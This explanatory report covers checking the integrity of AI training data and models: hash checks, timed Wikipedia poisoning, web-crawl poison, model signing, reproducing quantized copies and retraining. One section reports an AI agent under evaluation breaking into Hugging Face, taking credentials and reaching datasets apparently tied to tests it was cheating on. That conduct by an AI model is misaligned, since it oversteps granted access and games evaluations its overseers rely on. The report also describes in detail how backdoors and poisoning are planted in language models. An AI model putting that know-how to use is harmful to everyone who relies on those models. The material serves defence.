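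The program also shrinks images to 256 by 256 pixels by default, so the curator's hashes don't match the resized files. A company that wants to check its stored copy before each training run has to record new hashes.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want curators to scrape their own lists periodically, inspect whatever has changed, and remove or flag it. If curators then recorded new hashes for harmlessly altered images, some of those images could be kept. But Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within five months of its release, far too many for people to inspect.

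### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live site. Instead, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, publishes regular copies known as dumps, and everyone who downloads a given dump gets the same text. That rules out a split view, but an attacker can still time an edit to get into the dump. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely be copied. An edit made just before the copying program reaches the article only has to survive until then, and it stays in the dump even if volunteers later revert it on the live page.

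When Carlini and colleagues did their study, dumps of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. Wikimedia published the starting time, *t*₀, so an attacker could estimate when a program would reach article *i* from its place in the previous dump:

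$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (\hat t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

If the last dump copied an article nine hours after starting, the attacker would edit the article about nine hours into the next one. Most predictions of the copying time were correct to within about 30 minutes, though the true time was itself uncertain by up to another half hour. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so many edits would have lasted long enough to be copied.

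The researchers then calculated how many edits would end up in the dump if the attacker shifted every one by the same amount of time, *a*:

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\bigl(1-\mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\text{low}}]\bigr)$$

Here *D* is the set of articles, and *t*ᵢ^low and *t*ᵢ^high are the earliest and latest times the program could have copied article *i*. The first bracket is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before the latest time. The second is zero if the edit might come too late and one otherwise. With the best value of *a*, the result is 0.065.

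This is the source of the claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The six agencies present the figure as a maximum ("as much as 6.5%"). It is better read as a cautious estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit would succeed, about one in fifteen, because the calculation uses the copying time less favourable to the attacker in each bracket and allows only one attempt per article. As a share of the whole encyclopedia it is unrealistic, because the attacker would have to edit every article without running into rate limits or bans, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

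The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on how much of the training data comes from it. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, at 0.067% of documents. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of the dataset.

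A hash check does not protect against malicious edits already in a Wikimedia dump. Wikimedia can only hash the dump after making it, so every recipient's copy will match the hash, including the malicious edits. The curator has to defend against them earlier, while taking the snapshot.

One option is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker cannot tell when to strike. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the copying is spread over 24 hours, the protected share of articles is about

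$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 90\%$$

This treats every article as average, but an attacker would choose quiet pages or languages with few moderators. An attacker with many accounts could also restore the edit each time someone removed it.

Another option is to hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. But a delay only helps if a person can recognise the edit as malicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poisoned training data that survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. They did not test Wikipedia edits, and Wikipedia's moderators might do better than those defences, but a longer review would help little against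 poison of that sort.

Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. It has since changed its dumps, though apparently not for this reason. In January 2026 it decided to publish files from a new dump system and end the mid-month run, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. Ending the mid-month run halves the attacker's opportunities, but the entry doesn't mention a random order or a review period. The old system also continues to produce the standard file of current articles, so the timing attack may still work on that file.

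### Fresh web crawls

Text datasets often start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. A hash can show that a company's copy of the archive is exact. But a page the crawler has just visited has no earlier approved version to compare it with, and no moderator has read it.

Some deliberately bad text has already entered Common Crawl this way. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 564 distinct documents there that came from tools opponents of AI use against crawlers. Most came from tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

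Filtering out low-quality data is a poor substitute for checking data against a reference copy. When the researchers inspected samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand, they found defects in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, almost as much as the 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code that passed, because such filters mostly check a document's form rather than its correctness.

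An attacker doesn't need to own a website either. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted public comment would reach a training dataset, by replacing real comments in archived pages and running the pages through Dolma 3's filters:

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive text extraction, and the share of the resulting documents that pass the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place 250 poisoned documents. If the attacker tried only pages that already had comments, the number would be a little over 6,000 by the same figures, although some of those pages would require an account or block automated posts.

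Without a reference copy, a developer can check whether sources agree, for example by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker then has to control many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues suggested this approach and left the design to future work, whereas the six agencies say that users of crawled data should rely on it. Neither document reports a test of it. The rule would discard accurate material that appears in only one place, and automated comments could create false agreement across thousands of unrelated sites.

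Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. The earlier copy then serves as a kind of reference, but legitimate pages change constantly and new pages have no earlier copy. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet the data themselves against using web-crawled datasets until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

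## Signatures and rebuilds: who vouches for a hash

A company that downloads a model for the first time has no saved hash to compare it with. Digital signatures ease this problem. If the company knows who should have signed the release, it can accept the files and their hashes from any source, even one an attacker controls, because the attacker cannot produce the right signature for altered files.

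### From a manifest to a named signer

A signer has two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays secret and produces signatures, while the public key lets anyone check them. If *M* is a manifest, *sk* the private key and *pk* the public key, then

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(M,s)\in\{\text{accept},\ \text{reject}\}$$

Verification fails if anyone changes a single byte of the manifest, or if the signature came from a different private key.

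The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for applying this to models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain its parts. For the university laboratory's folder of four files, the process would run as follows:

1. The laboratory runs a signing program, which hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
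2. The program signs the manifest with the laboratory's private key, so one signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.
3. It writes the manifest and signature to a separate small file, the bundle, and leaves the model files as they were.
4. The laboratory publishes the bundle alongside the model.
5. The software company downloads both and tells its verification program which signer it expects.
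6. The program checks that the expected signer signed the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with it.

The bundle is detached from the model, so the same method works for any file format, and nobody has to repackage a 140 GB model to sign it. A bundle can also cover datasets.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. An attacker can replace the model, sign the replacement with their own key and publish a technically valid bundle, so only the mismatch with the expected signer reveals the attack. The documentation for the verification tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, therefore has the user type in the signer's identity. If the company copies that identity from the model's download page, it may copy the attacker's. The researcher who impersonated organisations on Hugging Face in 2023 showed how readily people accept a plausible account name. The company should therefore get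 the identity from another source, such as a contract or an earlier release.

With OMS, the laboratory can sign using its own certificate system, a certificate it issued to itself, or a bare pair of keys. In these cases, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the verifier checks the signature with the public key of a signer it already knows. The laboratory then has to guard the private key for as long as it publishes models. Anyone who copies the key can sign in the laboratory's name, and the signatures won't show that the key was stolen.

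### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Sigstore, a signing service that OpenSSF supports, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the service as the default way to sign models.

The laboratory's training program or a staff member logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate linking the account to a public key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. Once the program or staff member has signed the manifest, Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record where people can add entries but nobody can quietly remove them. The laboratory publishes the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

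The certificate has probably expired by the time the software company downloads the model. The signature still counts, because the log entry shows that the laboratory signed while the certificate was valid.

The laboratory can also check the log for signatures it didn't make. An insider who can log in as the company can still get a certificate and sign a malicious model, and anyone who downloads it soon afterwards will find a valid signature. But the insider can't hide that signature from a company that watches the log. Sigstore's developers go too far when they say that checking the log means a rogue insider cannot release new models as if the company had signed them.

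A stolen Sigstore signing key is almost useless because its certificate soon expires, but a thief who takes over the account can request new certificates until somebody locks them out. The software company also has to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the operators of the log, which it wouldn't have to do with a bare key. Organisations that don't want to reveal when they sign models can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't watch the log for them.

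### Who signs models

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version just before publication and marks the model's page with a badge. To check a model, a user downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source tool. NVIDIA recommends checking the tool's own hash when installing it, because a counterfeit tool could report success for any file.

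The instructions tell users to fetch the certificate from the same service that supplies the model, which is as risky as keeping a reference hash beside the file it verifies. A user who saved the certificate earlier, or obtained it elsewhere, would notice if it were replaced.

NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. A user can confirm that NVIDIA published this copy, but has to trust NVIDIA's claim that it matches Meta's original.

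Kaggle, Google's model hub, has experimented with signing models for their authors. OpenSSF describes a prototype that signs each model as its author uploads it with the usual tools. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, lists both NGC and Kaggle as adopters. Automatic signing removes most of the work for authors, but it protects a model only from the upload onward. If an intruder edits the weights on the laboratory's server before the upload, Kaggle signs the edited version. When OpenSSF launched the signing software, it complained that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training. Signing inside the training program, as Sigstore proposes, shortens the gap between training and signing.

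On Hugging Face, publishers can sign commits (recorded changes to a repository). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared signing there with signing on three other services. The study counted a signature as sound if the key was available and valid, nothing had expired, and the signature matched what it was meant to cover.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Approach to signing | Sound signatures |
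|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Container images | Supplied a dedicated tool | 100% |
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required it | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Played it down | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | Took no position | 20.2% |

The last column gives the share of existing signatures that were sound, not the share of packages or models that were signed. The figures predate NVIDIA's adoption of OMS, so they describe signing when Hugging Face left it to volunteers, not the state of the hub in late 2026.

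Even a valid commit signature covers only one change. Suppose the laboratory signs the commit that adds its weights, and an intruder with its password later adds an unsigned commit that replaces tokenizer.json. The repository still displays the genuine signature, but it doesn't cover the new tokenizer. An OMS manifest lists every file in the folder, so the replacement would fail the check.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what makes people sign. Maven's requirement produced near-universal signing, and Docker Hub's dedicated signing tool was associated with better signatures. Well-publicised attacks and new security standards had no visible effect, and maintainers who had signed a package once tended to keep doing so. The four registries differ in many other ways, so the causes are less certain than the percentages. But the results suggest that a hub can do more by signing automatically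 or requiring signatures than by warning its users about attacks.

### Checking hosted models after a break-in

An AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained internal credentials. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to find out whether the intruder had altered the models it hosts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It described its own container images and published packages as "verified clean".

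The finding about Hugging Face's own software is stronger than the one about its public models, because the company could check the software against earlier records. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's account of a later report, the images and packages matched their expected hashes. The July statement mentions no such comparison for the public models. It describes how Hugging Face used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and separate real effects from decoys.

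Hugging Face published the later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company states that the intruder accessed the contents of five datasets, apparently related to the tests it was trying to cheat on, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected. According to noze, the intruder also gained write access to the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

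Given these findings, the models were probably not tampered with. But the findings are based on the actions that Hugging Face was able to recover, and users have to trust the company's account of them. If a publisher had signed a model before uploading it, any user could have checked their own copy during the investigation without relying on Hugging Face. A signature that the hub added at upload would have been less reassuring, because an intruder with enough access might have used the hub's signing system.

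### Valid signatures on bad models

Like a matching hash, a valid signature cannot reveal poisoning that happened before publication, so a laboratory can unknowingly sign a backdoored model. If somebody later discovers the backdoor, the signature helps identify exactly which files the laboratory released, so the company can find out whether it used them and whom to contact.

An attacker who steals the laboratory's identity, or hijacks the automated pipeline that builds and signs its releases, can put a valid signature on a malicious model. The software company cannot detect this from the signature alone. It can wait a few days before using a new release, which gives the laboratory time to notice an unexpected entry in the log, but waiting also delays security fixes.

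The laboratory's signature on a flawed model also remains valid after the laboratory withdraws the model, so the company needs to pin the version it wants as well as check the signer.

Signatures also rely on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve those behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Its owner could then sign a malicious model in anybody's name. US agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The NSA wants national security systems moved quickly, partly because signature algorithms built into hardware can be difficult to replace later, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). One of the new signature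 standards, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems that its AI model Claude had found. A panel of 21 cryptographers concluded that, at the sizes ML-DSA uses, the new attack needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The cryptographers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, advise continuing the move, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace.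 Being able to replace schemes easily would also help if the discoveries that US agencies announced on 2 December turn out to affect signatures.

### Templates and configuration files

A user's text usually passes through other software before it reaches the model. A template adds instructions and formatting, and a script may edit the model's answer before the user sees it. Configuration files control both. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that an attacker can change a system's output through these files alone. It demonstrates the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models without altering their weights, their training data or the software that runs them.

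Arif and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine model, changes the accompanying text files and uploads the package again. A company that verified only the weights would find them authentic. They write that organisations routinely verify weights but leave these text files weakly protected. This seems to overstate how often weights are verified, given how few of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound in 2024, but the weak protection of the text files is a good reason to sign the whole folder. The altered files would then fail to match the original publisher's manifest.

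A complete manifest is not always enough. Templates and scripts often come from a separate repository or an example notebook, in which case the model's manifest won't list them and somebody has to sign them separately. The hospital may also have legitimate reasons to edit a template, and would then need to record and sign its own version. If the hospital accepts the person who uploaded the altered package as the signer, that person can sign everything in it. The attack works only on organisations that use the supplied files, so a company that loads only the weights and writes its own template and scripts would not run the attacker's.

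### Quantized copies and the signed original

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy made by someone other than the original laboratory. Quantization divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short code. A simple 4-bit scheme has only 16 possible codes, and the program multiplies each code by a scale shared by the whole block. With a scale of 0.02, for instance, a weight of 0.137 becomes code 7, which the program reads back as 0.14.

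The quantized file has different bytes from the original, so the laboratory's signature doesn't apply to it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it. A dishonest person could add a backdoor during quantization and sign the result. To confirm that the copy came from the signed original without other changes, someone has to quantize the original again and get exactly the same file.

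Software developers call this approach reproducible builds. Independent people compile a program from its published source code and compare the result with the version its makers distribute. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite a rate of over 96% for packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian. They then tested whether the same approach would work for quantized models, treating the copy *Q* as the output of a transformation *T*:

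$$Q=T(W,\theta,C,M;E)$$

- *W* is the full-precision weights.
- *θ* is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor.
- *C* is calibration data, statistics about which weights matter most.
- *M* is everything besides the weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template.
- *E* is the environment: the version of the quantizing software, the compiler, the type of processor and the compiler's settings.

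In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild a file bit for bit. The original weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a full record of the build environment. Only 19 named the version of the quantizing software in their descriptions, and none gave the compiler or the processor type.

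Liu and Tsai acknowledge that the zero is partly a result of the format, because GGUF has no standard field for the environment. Rebuilding may still be possible. They tried to rebuild one 4-bit file and one 8-bit file from each of four repositories that had published their full-precision weights and calibration data. The table shows how many files they rebuilt exactly.

| | From the published description | With the missing settings, on x86 | With the missing settings, on Arm |
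|---|---|---|---|
| Four 4-bit files | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four 8-bit files | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All eight | 1 | 7 | 5 |

One setting missing from the descriptions was the quantization recipe. They gave only the name of a standard preset, but for three of the models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A determined verifier can recover the actual recipe from the header of the quantized file. For one of the three models, Liu and Tsai rebuilt none of the publisher's 23 quantized versions from the preset names, but all 23 from the recipes.

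The other setting controls how the compiler handles arithmetic. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can combine the two steps and round once. The results differ very slightly. Because the quantizing software searches for the best scale for each block, a tiny difference can make it choose a different scale, which changes the codes. For the newer models, the x86 version used separate steps by default, so it matched the published files once the recipe was right. The Arm version combined the steps unless Liu and Tsai turned this off.

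Turning it off everywhere would barely reduce model quality. In their test on one small model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposed change to the quantizing software would add this option, but the maintainers had not adopted it by September 2026.

The 4-bit file that Liu and Tsai could not rebuild came from an older version of the software, which adapts to the exact processor it runs on. The best of six attempts matched 170 of 339 tensors. Calibration data was another obstacle. When they recalculated it for one model from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original, and the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file, and that file's hash belongs in the signed manifest.

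All four repositories came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. The seven successes therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would work for the other 194.

### Partial rebuilds and faithful copies of bad models

If a verifier can't reproduce the environment, even an untampered copy will differ slightly from the rebuilt one, and the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Liu and Tsai found that simple statistics could distinguish these differences from randomly placed tampering above a certain amount. But a verifier who allowed for the variation between untampered copies in their tests could miss changes to just under 0.2% of the weights, or about two million weights in a model with 1.1 billion at 4-bit precision. Carefully chosen changes were even harder to detect. The researchers slightly adjusted the weights for a single word so that a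 model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the change.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file is cheaper, but it also favours a careful attacker. If the attacker has altered *m* of *N* blocks and the verifier rebuilds *k* of them, the probability of detection is

$$P=1-\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{m}$$

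The verifier must rebuild about 7% of the file to have a 95% chance of detecting tampering that altered 40 blocks. The share rises to about 53% if four blocks were altered and 95% if only one was. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rebuilding the whole file and requiring an exact match. Under their proposal, whoever quantizes a model would sign a manifest of all five inputs, independent volunteers would rebuild the copy, and a public log would record whether they succeeded. Ordinary users could check the log instead of rebuilding the copy themselves. Nobody would have to trust the quantizer's honesty, but the system would need volunteers with time and computers.

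Even an exact match would not cover the text files. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because the software writes local file names into the section of a GGUF file that also holds the chat template. A quantizer could therefore have altered the template and still passed. Their proposed manifest would specify which template the quantizer used, but someone would still have to read the template. The same is true of calibration data, because a dishonest quantizer could follow every step correctly but choose data that damages the model.

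The original weights may also be malicious. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it. The laboratory's signature on such a model would be genuine, tests of the original might find nothing wrong, and every honest rebuilder would produce the same harmful copy. An organisation that plans to run the quantized version has to test it directly, because checking the signature and rebuilding the model don't test how it behaves.

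## Retraining from scratch on verified data

An owner who suspects a backdoor can discard the model and train a new one from random weights on verified data. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger or which weights hold the backdoor, because the new model reuses none of the old weights. However, the new model can still learn a backdoor if even a small amount of poisoned data remains.

### The procedure

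Suppose the university laboratory discovers that an intruder has had access to its storage for three months. It would then:

1. Use its version records to find the last dataset that someone checked before the intrusion.
2. Remove anything in it that now looks suspect, replacing it from an independent source where possible.
3. Hash every remaining item and compare the results with the manifest made at the time of the check.
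4. Check the training code, software packages and tokenizer against copies from before the intrusion.
5. Give the new model random weights and train it.
6. Compare the new model with the old one, on ordinary inputs and on any suspected triggers.

The finished weights *W* depend on the training code *A*, the data *D* and the starting weights *W*₀:

$$W=A(D,W_0)$$

Retraining from random starting weights is certain to remove the backdoor if the data and code are also clean, because the attacker then has no influence on the result. An attacker who still controls the starting weights, the data or the code can put the backdoor back.

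The software company that fine-tuned the laboratory's model is in a weaker position, because it would still start from the laboratory's weights if it repeated its fine-tuning on verified emails. It needs a retrained model from the laboratory or a different model. It should also distrust any training examples that the suspect model wrote or labelled.

Retraining on verified data can rebuild a backdoor if the original check missed some of the poison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures. They added a small white pattern to 500 pictures and gave them all the same label. Retraining from scratch did not weaken the backdoor when they had removed less than 80% of the poisoned pictures, so just over 100 remaining poisoned pictures could sustain it. In a second test, they swapped labels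 between cats and dogs, and the retrained model became more accurate with each further batch of mislabelled pictures they removed.

The comparison in the last step, between the retrained model and the old one, can miss a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. When these models later worked as agents, certain file paths in a request could make them download and run an attacker's script. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the unpoisoned one 58.3%, so similar scores would not have shown that the old model was safe. When requests contained the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model in the strongest version of the attack issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, while unpoisoned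 models never did. A laboratory that doesn't know the trigger can look for real requests on which its two models disagree, but models from two unpoisoned training runs also disagree occasionally.

### How little poison is enough

In the largest experiment on this question, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The experiment is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

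The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they repeated every run three times with different random seeds.

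Souly and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise ended above 200 for models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

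The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a smaller share of the data for each larger model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues then tried a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

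When they continued training on clean data, this backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run it decayed roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so each further reduction took longer than the last. Just after the poisoning, the model also sometimes switched language for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

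Poisoning a model during fine-tuning took even fewer examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A company that retrains only its fine-tuned version therefore can't assume that 100 leftover poisoned examples are harmless.

These experiments cover a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poison. Souly and colleagues also didn't follow their pretraining backdoors through the full training that turns a model into an assistant, and in their smaller tests such training removed most of the effect. Hu and colleagues' results weaken both reservations. Their backdoor triggers a usable attack, survived later training on clean data, and still worked occasionally when poison made up one token in 200,000. That is about 500,000 tokens in their dataset of 100 billion,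 close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

### Outnumbering the poison

In their data security guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies advise developers to add more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases where the poisoned examples are few and the model is still in training.

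Adding clean data doesn't protect a model against backdoors. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest ones, but 250 poisoned documents could backdoor them just as easily. More web data could even make things worse, since it gives the attacker more places to plant documents. If a source contains one poisoned document per million, collecting ten times as much from it brings in ten times as many poisoned documents.

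The advice suits poison that makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. Their results approximately followed a power law:

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

If clean data dilutes the poison tenfold, the damage shrinks by a factor of 10ᵃ. The exponent *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so a developer can't apply a single value from the study elsewhere. But in this case the damage does depend on the poisoned share of the data, as the agencies assume. Adding clean data therefore gives some protection against clumsy vandalism, but a developer who expects a backdoor has to find the poisoned data.

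### What a filter would have to catch

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the laboratory wants fewer than 100 to remain. Its filter must catch at least 901, or 90.1%. The demand rises with the attacker's effort:

| Planted documents | Filter must catch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 151 | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 99.0% |

The target of 100 comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, which failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. They didn't locate the threshold in between, and another attack might need fewer documents. The table shows how demanding the task is, but 99 remaining documents aren't necessarily safe.

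Existing filters may fall well short. The public pipeline that let through most of Poison Fountain's code would leave about 936 of 1,000 such documents in place. An attacker can also write backdoor text that contains little for a filter to detect. Hu and colleagues compared imitation conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger with ordinary prose that states the rule as if it were a fact. One prose document, a note on a routine software fix, mentioned that a certain file path now sets off the download. In most of their tests, the prose produced a considerably stronger backdoor than the conversations, and it has no conversation format for a filter to search for.

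Inspecting a random sample is no substitute either. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model contains about 260 million documents. A sample of 10,000 would include, on average, 0.04 of the attacker's 1,000 documents. Goel and colleagues assume that developers find some poison by checking a random sample. That is reasonable when 1% of the data is bad, as in their main poisoning test, but not when the poisoned share is this small.

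A strict filter that wrongly rejects 1% of good documents would lose the laboratory 2.6 million of them, which would hardly affect the model. But nobody could read all the rejected documents to find out whether an attack had taken place, or what the trigger was. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend anomaly detection and data cleaning before every training run, but they describe filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no method. Since no one has read the data at this scale, "verified" before pretraining mostly means that it came from sources somebody has reason to trust.

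### The cost of a new training run

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *T*. Roughly two of the six go into making each prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. For Souly and colleagues' largest model,

$$6NT = 6\times(13\times10^{9})\times(260\times10^{9})\approx 2\times10^{22}$$

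If a data centre GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, the run takes about 14,000 GPU-hours, or nine days on 64 GPUs, and costs around $42,000. The smallest model in the study needs about 30 GPU-hours, which almost any organisation can pay for.

A well-funded laboratory or a medium-sized software company could therefore repeat the 13-billion-parameter run. The cost rises steeply with size because a larger model also trains on more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters needs 100 times the computing, or about $4 million on the same assumptions. Many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which raises the cost in proportion. These figures exclude failed runs, staff, and the further training that makes a model useful as an assistant.

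Most people who download a model don't have its training data, which is a bigger obstacle to retraining than money. If the laboratory hasn't published its data, the hospital and the software company can't repeat the training at any price. Only the original developer can retrain the original model on verified data, and the others have to trust that it did so properly.

### Training in parts and taking a vote

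A different training method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), limits the effect of poisoned data without requiring anyone to find it. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

A hash function assigns each example to a part. The hash is used here only to make the assignment depend on the example alone, so an attacker who adds one example can't move the others. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so each model is trained on its examples in a fixed sorted order with a fixed random seed. Adding or deleting an example then changes one part, and so at most one vote.

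Let *n*₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and *n*₂ the number for its strongest rival. If *r* models switch from the winner to the rival, the winner has *n*₁ − *r* votes and the rival has *n*₂ + *r*. The result stands as long as

$$n_1-r\ \ge\ n_2+r+t$$

where *t* is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The number of added or deleted examples that the vote can tolerate is therefore

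$$r_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

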